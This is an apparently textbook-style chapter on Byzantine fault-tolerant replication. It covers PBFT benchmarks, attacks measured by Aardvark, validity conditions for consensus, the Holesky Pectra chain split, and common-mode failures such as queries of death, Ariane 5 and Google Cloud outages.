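Castro and Liskov used PBFT to build BFS, a replicated version of the Network File System (NFS), a standard way for computers to share files. They tested it on a benchmark that imitates software development by copying, reading and compiling files. BFS took 64.48 seconds, only 3% longer than the standard NFS server, which took 62.52 seconds.

This comparison somewhat understates the slowdown from replication, because the standard server wrote changed data to disk before replying, whereas BFS relied on the copies held by other replicas. An unreplicated version of BFS, which also did not wait for the disk, took 51.07 seconds, so replication itself added 26%. For an operation that did no work, replication raised the response time from 0.82 to 3.35 milliseconds. The relative slowdown therefore depends on how much other work the client and the server do.

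These tests measured only normal operation with a working primary, and the software did not yet include view changes. Castro and Liskov argued that this did not affect the results because they had fully implemented the rest of the protocol. In a later version of the work, which added a way to repair replicas, they reported that BFS ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than unreplicated NFS products.

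Much of the speed came from using message authentication codes instead of digital signatures for most messages. A sender computes a code from the message and a secret key that it shares with the receiver. On a processor of the time, a signature took 43 milliseconds to generate and a code about 10 microseconds. But only the receiver that shares the key can check a code, so a client has to attach a separate code for each replica. Clients could exploit this to attack the system.

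### Separating agreement from execution

In PBFT, all four replicas both order and execute requests, but only the ordering requires 3f + 1 machines. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) divides the two jobs between separate groups. Once the ordering group has agreed on a request's sequence number, 2f + 1 of its members certify the decision. Any machine can check this certificate, so the executing machines receive the same sequence of requests without negotiating it among themselves. They need only a correct majority, which means 2f + 1 machines to tolerate f faults.

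To tolerate one fault in each group, four machines order the requests and three execute them. The groups can share hardware, with three of the four ordering machines also executing requests. Having three executing machines instead of four saves storage and processing power, because executing requests usually takes more of both than ordering them. The ordering software is the same for every service, but the execution software differs. If each executing machine runs independently written software to avoid shared bugs, the service needs three versions of the program instead of four.

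The separation can also help protect secrets. In PBFT, an attacker who breaks into any one replica can read the data it holds and send it out, so adding replicas gives the attacker more targets. Yin and colleagues placed rows of filtering machines between the executing machines and the rest of the system. Executing machines can communicate only through the filters, which pass on a reply only if enough executing machines have jointly signed it. A compromised machine may still leak information by affecting when replies are sent.

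The joint signatures raised the response time for a small request from about 4 to 18 milliseconds. On a larger version of the file benchmark, an unreplicated server took 4,244 seconds, a replicated system that used a descendant of PBFT took 8,328, and the system with filters took 9,701. Replication without filters thus nearly doubled the running time, a far larger increase than Castro and Liskov measured. Yin and colleagues attributed much of the difference between their result and another earlier one to different software versions, so none of these slowdowns is a fixed property of Byzantine fault tolerance.

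### When one client stops the service

PBFT guarantees that requests eventually get replies, but it does not guarantee a particular speed during an attack. *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults* (Clement, Wong and colleagues, 2009) measured how several systems performed when one participant misbehaved, and introduced Aardvark, a system built to withstand such attacks. The table gives throughput in requests per second for PBFT, Zyzzyva (a later protocol designed to be faster) and Aardvark.

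| Condition | PBFT | Zyzzyva | Aardvark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 61,710 | 65,999 | 38,667 |
| One client sends inconsistent authentication codes | 0 | 0 | 38,667 |
| Primary delays its proposals by 1 ms | 5,041 | 27,776 | 38,542 |
| Primary delays its proposals by 100 ms | 1,097 | Crash | 37,903 |
| One client floods the network | Crash | Crash | 7,873 |
| One replica floods the network | 251 | 0 | 11,706 |

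In the attack with inconsistent codes, the client gave the primary a valid code and the backups invalid ones. The primary accepted the request and proposed it, but the backups could not verify it. They eventually replaced the primary, but the client then caused the same problem again.

By design, PBFT should recover between these interruptions and serve other clients, but the prototype went through repeated view changes, and the researchers never saw the experiment finish. Zyzzyva's recovery procedure was incomplete. The zeros are therefore partly due to unfinished software, and the researchers also attribute the damage from flooding to the prototypes. But they argue that the protocols are prone to such failures because their recovery procedures are complicated and programmers can easily overlook a case.

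PBFT replaces a primary only when a timer runs out, so a slow primary that stays just within the limit can keep its position while reducing the service to a small fraction of its normal speed. A faulty primary can also single out one client. In another test, it held one client to 1.25 requests per second while the others averaged 1,446. Amir, Coan and colleagues (2009), in *Prime*, also found that faulty machines can make some protocols extremely slow without violating safety or liveness.

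In Aardvark, clients sign their requests, so all correct replicas agree on whether a request is genuine. Checking signatures takes time, so a replica first checks an authentication code, which is faster to verify. If the code is valid but the signature is not, the replica ignores the client for ten minutes. Each replica also uses separate network hardware and message queues for clients and for each of the other replicas, so a flood of messages from one source doesn't block the others.

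The third change is to replace the primary regularly. After a five-second grace period, a primary must achieve at least 90% of the best throughput seen in the previous n views. The requirement then rises by 1% at each checkpoint until the primary fails to meet it. A faulty primary can therefore keep its position only by working almost as fast as a correct one.

Without faults, Aardvark handles 37% fewer requests per second than PBFT. Signatures cause most of this loss, since removing them raises throughput to 57,405 requests per second, while removing the regular view changes raises it only to 39,771. The loss matters less when requests take longer to execute. Clement and colleagues calculate that if each request takes 100 microseconds to execute, doubling the overhead of agreement would reduce PBFT's throughput by only about 12%.

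The researchers who designed Aardvark also chose the attacks, and they acknowledge that nobody can test every Byzantine behaviour. They also prove that, over a long enough period, Aardvark's throughput stays within a constant factor of its fault-free level. The proof assumes that the network delivers messages promptly, that at most f replicas are faulty and that correct clients send enough requests to keep the system busy.

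### Blockchains

Byzantine-tolerant replication is now used mainly in blockchains, which are shared records kept by parties that do not trust one another. Many of the protocols they use descend from Castro and Liskov's, including LibraBFT, which Facebook planned to use for its digital currency.

A current example is Alpenglow, which the machines that maintain the Solana blockchain adopted on October 21, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Solana Validators Adopt Anza's Alpenglow Upgrade Targeting 150-Millisecond Finality* (2026). Finality is the point after which the network treats a block of transactions as irreversible. In Solana, the weight of a machine's vote depends on its stake, the amount of currency committed to it. The fault bound therefore limits the share of stake behind faulty machines rather than their number. *What Solana's 150-Millisecond Finality Actually Guarantees* (Brooks,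 2026) notes that finality depends on reaching stake thresholds, machine availability and network conditions. The 150 milliseconds is a target, and an attacker or a bad connection can delay a decision well beyond it.

### Identical replicas, identical mistakes

A blockchain that runs its users' programs needs those programs to be deterministic. *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* (Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić, 2016) notes that state machine replication inherently requires determinism, and examines ways to accommodate programs that lack it. Determinism makes voting possible, but it also makes correct replicas behave alike on every input, including inputs that trigger a bug.

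Castro and Liskov encountered a software bug while running their own system, and the service continued to work correctly. They explain that PBFT can mask errors that occur independently at different replicas, including many non-deterministic bugs, but not an error that occurs at all of them. PBFT has every correct replica execute the same requests in the same order from the same state, so if request 57 triggers a deterministic bug, they all make the same mistake and the client receives matching wrong replies.

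Replicas that run different programs are less likely to share a bug, but correct replicas must still return matching replies so that the client can find the right one by voting. *BASE* (Rodrigues, Castro and Liskov, 2001) wraps each program so that it follows a common abstract description of the service, which lets replicas run distinct or even non-deterministic implementations.

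## Agreement is not correctness

Agreement means that no two correct replicas decide differently. It does not restrict what they decide, so a client can receive matching replies that are all wrong.

If every replica immediately outputs 0, whatever its input, the protocol satisfies agreement. It sends no messages, always finishes and tolerates any number of faulty machines. It is useless, though, because an aircraft computer built this way would always report an altitude of zero. Designers rule out such protocols by adding a validity condition, which ties the agreed value to the inputs or to an outside test. IC2, the rule that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander, is a validity condition for a single sender. When every replica has its own input, designers can choose among several conditions, some of which exclude very little.

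### Validity conditions compared on four replicas

Suppose replicas A, B, C and D each read their own altimeter and must agree on one altitude. A, B and C are correct and read 1,000 metres, but D is faulty and reports 9,000.

Under weak validity, if every replica is correct and all propose the same value, they must decide that value. D is faulty, so weak validity doesn't apply here, and the group may decide 9,000 or even 0.

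Strong validity also covers runs with faulty replicas. If all the correct replicas propose the same value, they must decide it, so the group must now decide 1,000. But real altimeters seldom match to the metre. If A, B and C read 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020, strong validity no longer applies, and 9,000 is allowed again.

A stricter condition requires the decision to be a value that some correct replica proposed. This allows only 1,000, 1,010 or 1,020, but four replicas cannot guarantee that the condition holds. They see four different claims and know only that at most one comes from a faulty replica, so whichever claim they choose may be the faulty replica's.

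Neiger's *Distributed Consensus Revisited* found that the number of replicas this condition needs grows with the number of possible values. If there are m possible values and n is at most mf, the inputs can be spread so that no value has more than f holders. All the holders of the chosen value may then be faulty, so n must be greater than mf. A 16-bit altimeter reading has 65,536 possible values, so tolerating one fault would take at least 65,537 replicas. The condition is practical only for short lists of options. *Efficient and Player-Optimal Strong Consensus* (Fitzi and Garay, 2002) provided efficient protocols for such cases. The only earlier solution that used the fewest possible replicas without cryptographic assumptions needed exponential computation and communication.

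For numbers, range validity is much easier to achieve. It requires the decision to lie between the lowest and highest values that correct replicas proposed. The four replicas can agree on the full list of claims, then discard the lowest and the highest and take one of the two that remain, here 1,010 or 1,020. If D had claimed 1,015, the replicas might have chosen that value, but it would still have been between two correct readings.

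Median validity requires a decision close to the median of the correct replicas' proposals. It cannot require the exact median, because the replicas can't identify which of them are faulty. In the example, that median is 1,010 if D is faulty and 1,020 if A is.

*Secure and Efficient Asynchronous Broadcast Protocols* (Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues, 2001) introduced external validity, which instead requires the decision to pass a test that every replica can apply for itself. A test for altitude might accept anything from 0 to 15,000 metres. It would reject a claim of 90,000 but accept D's 9,000, because it checks the value regardless of who proposed it.

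External validity alone would also allow a protocol that always outputs 5,000, so protocols usually add another condition. *An efficient validated asynchronous byzantine agreement protocol using committee* (2025), for example, requires that some participant proposed the value.

Blockchains rely on external validity to keep out blocks with wrongly signed transactions. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) point out in *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* that strong validity would almost never apply, because members rarely propose identical blocks, so faulty members could get invalid blocks accepted.

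Papers name these conditions differently, so a protocol's label is a poor guide to what it guarantees. *Recursive Energy Efficient Agreement* (2026) uses "strong validity" for the rule that the value must come from a correct replica. *Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (2025) uses "weak validity" for a rule that protects a value shared by all correct replicas even when others are faulty. Most of the literature calls that rule strong validity.

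### Which conditions a protocol can meet

*On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) treats a validity condition as a rule that assigns a set of allowed decisions to every possible combination of correct replicas and their inputs. The replicas don't know which combination they are in, so they must find a decision that is allowed in every combination consistent with what they have seen.

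In a synchronous network, the four replicas can agree on the list 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 9,000. At most one of these claims is faulty, and it could be any of them. Under range validity, the allowed decisions run from 1,000 to 1,020 if D is faulty, from 1,010 to 9,000 if A is faulty, and from 1,000 to 9,000 otherwise. Values from 1,010 to 1,020 are allowed in every case, so the group can safely choose one. If the decision must be a correct replica's claim, no choice is safe, because the source of any claim could be faulty.

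Civit and colleagues proved that this test is exact for synchronous networks. With signatures, a protocol can meet a non-trivial validity condition if and only if some computable rule always finds a decision allowed in every such case. Without signatures, n must also exceed 3f. A condition is trivial if some fixed value is always allowed, because replicas can then output that value without communicating.

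In a partially synchronous network, a replica may have to decide after hearing from only three of the four replicas. Suppose it has heard 1,000 from A, 1,010 from B and 9,000 from D. C may be correct and hold any value. If D is faulty, only decisions from 1,000 to 1,010 are certain to be in range, and if A is faulty, only those from 1,010 to 9,000. The only safe decision is 1,010, the middle of the three values. Civit and colleagues showed that this stricter test is exact when n is greater than 3f.

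Applying the two tests to the conditions above gives the smallest number of replicas that can tolerate f faults, where m ≥ 2 is the number of possible values.

| Validity condition | Synchronous, with signatures | Synchronous, no signatures | Partially synchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No bound | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Strong | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Within the range of correct inputs | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
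| Proposed by a correct replica | mf + 1 | 3f + 1 or mf + 1, whichever is larger | (m + 1)f + 1 |

Civit and colleagues proved that weakening the validity condition does not let a designer get below 3f + 1 in a partially synchronous network. When n is 3f or less, a protocol can meet only trivial validity conditions, which a protocol with a fixed output would also meet.

Agreement still requires many messages under a weaker validity condition. Weak validity excludes almost nothing. If the possible values are 0 and 1, a protocol may output 1 in every run except the one in which all replicas are correct and all propose 0. Yet Civit and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of messages required under any non-trivial condition grows with the square of f.

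*Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to protocols that must work whether the network is synchronous or asynchronous. If a protocol for *n* machines must tolerate *s* faults in a synchronous network and *a* faults in an asynchronous one, with *a* no larger than *s*, then 2*s* + *a* must be less than *n* for every non-trivial validity condition, even with signatures. So a protocol that must also survive unlimited delays can tolerate only a faulty minority when the network is synchronous, even if no machines are faulty during those delays (*a* = 0).

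External validity does not fit this theory well. It formally counts as trivial because a value that passes the test is always allowed. But as Civit and colleagues explain, a blockchain member cannot in practice output a client's signed transaction before receiving it, since that would require forging the signature.

### The undefined "bad plan"

The founding paper on the Byzantine generals left the question of correctness open. Lamport and colleagues began with two aims: all loyal generals should adopt the same plan, and a few traitors should not be able to make them adopt a "bad plan". They wrote that the second aim was hard to formalise because it required defining a bad plan, and that they would not attempt it.

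"The Byzantine Generals Problem" relies on a majority vote to keep a few traitors from causing the loyal generals to adopt a bad plan. The traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and the paper argues that in that case neither choice could be called bad. This argument judges a plan by the loyal generals' opinions. If fog hides half the enemy's army and every loyal general recommends an attack, the vote will produce a disastrous plan even without traitors.

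"The Byzantine Generals Problem" acknowledges that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a solution to the generals' problem ensures only that all the processors use the same meaningless value. For important inputs, it recommends several separate devices, such as redundant radars in a missile defence system.

Lamport and colleagues noted that when processors read a working device at slightly different moments, taking the median of their readings keeps the result within the range the device supplied. This ensures a reasonable result only if that range is reasonable.

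### When most of the network was wrong

In February 2025, a test version of Ethereum showed what can happen when the check behind external validity is wrong. Ethereum is a blockchain in which members called validators cast votes weighted by stake. Each validator relies on two programs. An execution client runs the transactions in a block and checks the results, and a consensus client handles the voting. Independent teams write competing versions of both.

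On 24 February, developers activated an upgrade called Pectra on Holesky, a public network they used to rehearse changes to Ethereum. Pectra required execution clients to recognise deposits, the payments by which new validators commit their stake, at a particular address that differs between Ethereum networks. Beiko and Havel (2025) report in *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem* that three execution clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address for Holesky. Some used the main network's address, and others had none configured and defaulted to a string of zeros. According to ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses*, the shared specification gave only the main network's address.

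The three misconfigured clients soon accepted a block that handled a deposit wrongly, while the other two, Erigon and Reth, rejected it. The chain split, and most validators followed the invalid branch.

Ethereum settles blocks in two stages. A checkpoint becomes justified when validators with two-thirds of the stake vote for it, and it becomes final once the next checkpoint is also justified.

ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* reports that at 22:44 UTC, less than an hour after the upgrade, validators with 65% of the stake were voting for the invalid branch, just short of the two-thirds needed to justify a checkpoint. ChainSafe, which develops a consensus client, ran validators with about 6% of the stake, but an unrelated bug had kept most of them from voting. Its engineers hurried to repair them to help the network finalise. These validators all used Geth, so once repaired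 they also voted for the invalid branch, and its checkpoint became justified with 71% of the stake. The increase matches ChainSafe's share, so the repair probably pushed the bad checkpoint over the threshold.

The invalid branch never became final. The team behind Lighthouse, another consensus client, had already taken its validators offline to prevent that, and ChainSafe shut down its own at 23:24. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025) quotes Tim Beiko, who chaired the developers' call three days later, as referring to an "invalid, finalized chain". But the post-mortem he co-wrote describes the invalid block only as justified, and ChainSafe's records from early March still show the last checkpoint before the upgrade as the latest final one.

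### Two weeks to recover

The developers soon corrected the address, but the network did not recover. On the call, Beiko estimated that only about 10% of the stake was on the valid branch. Sigma Prime's *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, an account by the Lighthouse team, explains why repaired machines had trouble switching. Once a consensus client sees a justified checkpoint, it ignores every block that does not descend from that checkpoint. A client that is catching up also follows the branch with the most votes without checking the transactions. Both rules normally help machines find the right chain, but here they led machines back to the wrong one. Sigma Prime had to add a setting that let operators specify the bad block and exclude everything built on it.

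Ethereum also penalises validators that cast contradictory votes, which is called slashing. Many validators that had voted for the invalid branch could not support the valid one without breaking this rule, and their software blocked such votes to protect their stake. On 27 February, EthStaker, a group that advises operators, told them not to remove this protection. A day later it told them to remove it, because the developers had decided to accept mass slashing to bring enough votes to the valid branch.

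The attempt failed to reach two-thirds. The developers then spent another ten days persuading operators to join the valid branch, which regained finality on 10 March, two weeks after the split. So many validators were now waiting to leave that the queue would take about a year and a half to clear. The developers replaced Holesky with a new test network, Hoodi, to continue testing.

The same rescue probably would not work on the main network. One participant in the call argued that people with real money at stake would never accept the slashing of a majority, and that users would abandon Ethereum before it had gone three weeks without finality.

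The incident does not contradict any theorem about Byzantine faults. Validators that accept an invalid block count as Byzantine even if their operators are honest, so well over a third of the stake was faulty and no guarantee applied. But nobody could have detected this from the votes alone. Anyone who trusted the count would have wrongly sided with 71% of the stake and three of the five execution clients.

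### What a machine can check

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) distinguishes three properties. Protocol agreement means the replicas reach the same decision, semantic validity means the decision passes the application's test, and execution safety means carrying it out does no harm. Passing the test implies safety only if the test covers everything that must not happen. In the paper's example, a group of validators approves write access for a read-only account. Every validator follows the voting rules and signs correctly, but the change breaches a boundary meant to isolate parts of the system.

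A replica cannot check weak, strong or range validity by inspecting the final decision, because it doesn't know which inputs came from correct replicas. It can instead follow a procedure that guarantees the validity condition, such as discarding the f highest and f lowest values. The guarantee still depends on the unchecked assumption that at most f replicas are faulty.

External validity is the condition a machine can test directly, if the answer follows from data it holds. It can verify a signature, confirm that an account has enough money or rerun a block's transactions. But the test may depend on a setting that somebody has to supply correctly, as it did on Holesky. Erigon and Reth were right because they had the correct deposit contract address, which counting votes could not have established.

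Some questions have no such test. Four altimeters set to the same wrong air pressure will agree closely on a false altitude, and a decision within the range of their readings will satisfy range validity. Detecting the error requires independent evidence, such as a radar measurement of height above ground or a correct pressure report.

After Holesky, the Ethereum developers began adding a way for operators to retrieve and compare their clients' settings, so that a mismatch causes an error before an upgrade takes effect. In Ethereum's *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports*, the Besu team concluded that a program should stop when a setting is missing rather than fall back on a default. Comparing settings would have caught the Holesky error because two of the five clients had the right address. If all five had had the same wrong address, the comparison would have found no mismatch, and the chain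 would not have split to reveal the mistake.

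## Requests that bring down every replica

If every replica runs the same flawed program, a single request can stop them all. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* defines a "query of death" as a request whose contents trigger a failure in the process that handles it. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) call it a "poison request" or "poison pill". The resulting outage is a common-mode failure, in which several replicas fail from one shared cause.

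### How one request spreads

Many services run several copies of a program and send each request to only one of them. AWS's *Shuffle Sharding* describes how a single bad request can still crash every copy. When the first copy crashes, the caller gets no answer and tries the second, which crashes too, and so on until none is left. Retrying works well when a machine is at fault, but it spreads the failure when the request itself causes the crash.

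Retries also multiply when a service has several layers. In an example from Google, three layers of software each try a failed request four times, so one user click can reach the database 64 times. The example concerns overload, but a request that crashes the database program could also reach it 64 times.

In a search engine, a harmful query can crash many machines without being retried. Google's search sends each query to thousands of machines in parallel because each holds only part of the index. High Scalability's *Strategy*, which summarises a lecture by the Google engineer Jeff Dean, explains that one query can therefore take down a whole cluster, and that thousands of machines take quite a while to recover.

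In state machine replication, the protocol itself delivers the request to every replica. Four PBFT replicas would agree that the bad request is number 57, and all four would crash when they executed it. Separating ordering from execution, as Yin and colleagues did, would keep the ordering machines running because they never execute the request, but they would still pass it to all the execution machines, which would crash.

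Restarting the replicas may not help. According to *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020), a replica that keeps its state on disk can recover by loading a saved copy of that state and redoing the commands logged since then. If the log includes the request that caused the crash, the replica will crash again each time it restarts and redoes that request, which engineers call a crash loop.

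Even after the harmful request is removed, the service may have too few healthy servers to handle normal traffic. If a service can normally handle 10,000 requests per second and only a tenth of its servers are healthy, Google calculates that traffic would have to drop to about 1,000 requests per second before the service could stabilise. Otherwise, each restarted server is overloaded as soon as it comes back.

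### None or all

The outcome of a deterministic program depends only on its current state *s* and the input *x*. Let F be the set of all pairs (*s*, *x*) on which the program fails by crashing, hanging or returning a wrong answer.

When *n* replicas running this program are all in state *s* and receive input *x*, they all fail if (*s*, *x*) is in F, and none fail otherwise. This is because membership of F depends only on the state and the input, which are the same for every replica.

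If a request makes all *n* replicas fail, the group exceeds its fault bound regardless of its size. A crash stops the group from answering but causes no conflicting decisions, so the group loses liveness but keeps agreement. If the replicas instead all return the same wrong answer, the client has no reason to doubt it.

State machine replication keeps the replicas in the same state by design. A replica that has fallen behind survives only until it catches up and executes request 57, the request that brought down the others.

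Real replicas are less uniform than the argument assumes. They may differ in free memory or in the timing of their internal tasks, and a bug that depends on such details may affect one replica but not another. Replicas that divide the traffic among themselves have also handled different earlier requests, so they may be in different states. To avoid relying on these accidental differences, a designer has to make the replicas differ deliberately in their programs, states or inputs. The usual remedy is to use different implementations. Identical copies of an AI model that receive the same input raise the same problem.

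### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

A group of four replicas can tolerate one failure. If each replica has a 0.01 chance of failing during some period and they fail independently, the chance that two or more fail is about 0.0006.

Now suppose that a tenth of each replica's failures come from a shared cause that makes all the replicas fail together. Each replica still fails with probability 0.01, but the whole group now fails at once with probability 0.001. Each replica's chance of failing on its own is now about 0.009, so the chance that two or more fail separately is about 0.0005. These chances add up to about 0.0015, two and a half times the earlier figure.

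Adding replicas reduces only the risk from separate failures. The table gives the chance, per million periods, that more than f replicas fail.

| Replicas (n) | Failures tolerated (f) | All failures independent | One tenth from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 592 | 1,480 |
| 7 | 2 | 34 | 1,025 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 1,001 |

Going from four replicas to ten cuts the group's risk of failure about 300-fold if failures are independent, but only by a third with the shared cause. No number of replicas can bring that risk below 1,000 per million. Once there are ten replicas, halving the probability of the shared cause reduces the risk more than any amount of extra hardware.

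### When an attacker chooses the input

In the model, the shared cause is an accident that happens once in a thousand periods. For a software flaw, that figure reflects how often ordinary traffic triggers it, so it is a poor guide to how often an attacker would trigger it on purpose.

Suppose a program fails on one value of a 64-bit field. At a million random requests a day, ordinary traffic would hit that value about once in 50 billion years, so it would be right to leave the flaw out of a reliability model. An attacker who finds the flaw by reading the source code needs only one request to trigger it, and can send that request again whenever the replicas restart. The risk from an attacker therefore depends on the chance that such a flaw exists and that the attacker finds it, and adding identical replicas reduces neither.

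The attacker may also be one of the replicas. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance for Nondeterministic Applications* considers programs whose results depend on choices made while they run. The primary sends these choices to the backups so that they can reproduce them. A faulty primary that knows of a bug can order operations in a way that triggers the bug and crashes the backups. One faulty replica can therefore stop the other three in a group of four, even though such a group is supposed to tolerate one fault.

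As a countermeasure, each backup starts a separate monitoring process before it executes a request. If the backup crashes or gets stuck, the monitor restarts it and treats the primary as a suspect. This helps the group recover and find the culprit, but only after the backups have failed.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference systems, with identical hardware and software, to measure its orientation and movement. One was active and the other ran as a standby, and the main computer was meant to switch to the standby if the active unit failed. On the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, both units shut down about 37 seconds into the flight sequence. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

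*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, traced the loss of the rocket to a single conversion of a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster early in its flight, so the number became too large.

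The conversion caused an error, and the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any error. The standby unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped in the next data cycle, 72 milliseconds later, although ESA's summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), describes the two failures as simultaneous. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the oncoming air.

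Both units took their own measurements, so their numbers may not have matched exactly, but any large enough value triggered the error. A third identical unit would have shut down for the same reason.

The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. It aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight only because Ariane 4 had needed this to restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could cause an error. They protected only four, partly to limit the load on the processor, and left the other three unprotected because they believed those values could not grow too large.

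The Lions report blamed a culture that considered only random hardware failures. Shutting down a processor and switching to the standby is sensible after a random fault, but when the cause is a design error, the same rule shuts down two units whose hardware is working. The board also found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the error. Nobody ran one, and the unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory.

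A similar pair of machines failed in October 2026 at a data centre serving Google's London region, this time without crashing. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the active and standby controllers meant to start the emergency generators ran identical logic and read the same voltage sensors. Engineers had disconnected one of the site's two main power feeds for repairs, but the sensors were on the side of the open switch that was still live. When the other feed failed, both controllers still detected a healthy supply, so neither started the generators. The batteries ran out after several minutes, and customers had disruptions for just over six hours.

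### Google Cloud on 12 June 2025

Google runs a program called Service Control that checks whether each request to its cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. Each region runs its own copy with its own database, so a broken machine in one region shouldn't affect another. These copies don't vote on results, but they run the same code, and Google replicates the quota policies to every region's database almost instantly.

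Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces the official incident report. On 29 May, Google began releasing new code for additional quota checks, region by region. The code did not handle missing data properly, but the release caused no problems because only a certain kind of policy would make the code run, and no such policy existed yet.

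At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy of that kind entered the database with some fields blank and reached every region within seconds. Each copy of Service Control read the blank fields, tried to use a missing value and crashed. The policy stayed in the database, so the copies crashed again each time they restarted. Users reported outages at services including Spotify and Discord, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

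Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had built a switch to turn off the new checks, and within 40 minutes they had used it everywhere. Most regions then recovered, but in the largest ones, so many copies restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all depended on. The copies should have waited for random, increasing intervals before trying again, but Google had not programmed them to do so. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

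The outage also took down the page where Google reports outages, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also ran their monitoring systems on Google Cloud, so these failed along with the services they monitored.

### Trying a request on one machine first

Google's search systems reduce the damage from a query of death with a canary request. *The Tail at Scale* explains that the server in charge of a query first sends it to only one or two machines. If they answer in reasonable time, the server sends the query to the thousands of others. If they crash or hang, the server marks the query as dangerous and doesn't send it to the rest.

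A single crash might be a coincidence, so the system tries the query on another machine to check whether the query is the cause. According to High Scalability, it rejects the query after a certain number of failures and logs it for engineers to examine. Google also replays a month of past queries against its software to find dangerous ones in advance, though new queries and software versions keep arriving.

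A canary adds little delay because the system waits for only one machine to answer it. In one Google service, a single machine replied within 10 milliseconds in 99% of cases, while the slowest machine in a full search replied within 140 milliseconds in 99% of cases. *The Tail at Scale* reports that all of Google's large search systems of this type use canaries, typically for every query.

Canaries work less well for a replicated bank account. Searching an index doesn't change it, but a replica that tries a withdrawal before the others ends up in a different state from them. A designer could run the test on a spare copy of the data, but would then have to maintain that copy and delay every request. The test would still detect only crashes and delays, because a canary that returns a wrong answer looks healthy.

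An attacker can still do damage by sending many different bad requests, each of which crashes one or two machines. Suppose a service has 1,000 machines, each machine takes a minute to restart, and every bad request crashes two. About eight new bad requests per second would keep all 1,000 machines down.

The method also assumes that the test machines are honest. In a Byzantine-tolerant group, a faulty replica could falsely report that a harmless request had crashed it, causing the others to reject the request. To prevent this, the group would need f + 1 reports before rejecting a request, or two in a group of four. If both reports are true, two replicas are already down, one more than the group can tolerate.

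### Blocking suspect requests

Once engineers know which request is causing the crashes, they can block it. Google recommends this for queries of death, and also advises limiting retries, for example to 60 per minute per process. AWS suggests moving a customer's problem requests to a separate group of machines, where they can't harm other customers. AWS calls this a reactive measure, because the damage usually has to occur before anyone can detect it.

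An attacker can evade a filter that blocks one exact request by changing an irrelevant detail and sending it again. A broader filter will catch more variations but may also reject legitimate requests. The replicas must also all skip the same requests. If one skips request 57 and another executes it, their states diverge, so the decision to skip it has to go through the agreement protocol like any other request.

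### Releasing changes gradually

Many shared failures begin with a change to the software or its settings. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the usual precaution of applying a change to a small part of the service for a limited time and comparing that part with the rest. Most users then don't notice if the changed part fails.

This works only if the trial triggers the flaw. Before its June 2025 outage, Google released the faulty code region by region, as it was supposed to, but without the policy that would make it run. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* compares the result to laying land mines across the regions, and notes that the outage came two weeks after the release. An attacker who knows of such a flaw can wait until the release has reached every machine before triggering it.

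Google had rolled out the code in stages, but not the data. It promised to send out globally shared data in steps, with enough time to detect problems, even where the business wants every region to have it immediately. It also promised to keep new features in critical programs off by default, so that engineers could switch them on gradually.

### Dividing the service into cells

A service that can't prevent a bad request from crashing every machine it reaches can still limit the number of machines exposed to that request. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* describes a cell as a complete, independent copy of a service that handles only some of its customers and shares no state with other cells. If one of ten cells fails, 90% of requests are unaffected.

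AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes how to isolate customers from one another better without adding machines. If eight machines serve many customers and any machine can serve any customer, one customer's bad request can bring down all eight. If the machines are split into four fixed pairs, the request brings down one pair and cuts off a quarter of the customers.

If customers are instead assigned to pairs that may overlap, eight machines can form 28 different pairs. A bad request still brings down two machines, but only the customers assigned to that pair, about one in 28, lose both of theirs. Of the other 27 pairs, 15 lose no machines and 12 lose one. Customers assigned to those 12 can still get service from the remaining machine if their software retries. AWS's Route 53, which translates internet names into addresses, assigns each customer's domain to four of 2,048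 virtual servers. That allows 730 billion combinations, and no two domains share more than two servers.

Cells protect customers in other cells, but not those in the cell that fails, because all its replicas execute the same request and fail together. An attacker who opens many accounts can also reach many cells. If each account is assigned a pair of machines from a pool of eight, four accounts whose pairs don't overlap are enough to bring down the whole service.

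The boundaries also don't contain faults that spread through shared data. Service Control already ran separately in each region in June 2025, but the blank policy reached every region through the data they shared.

### Continuing after a failure

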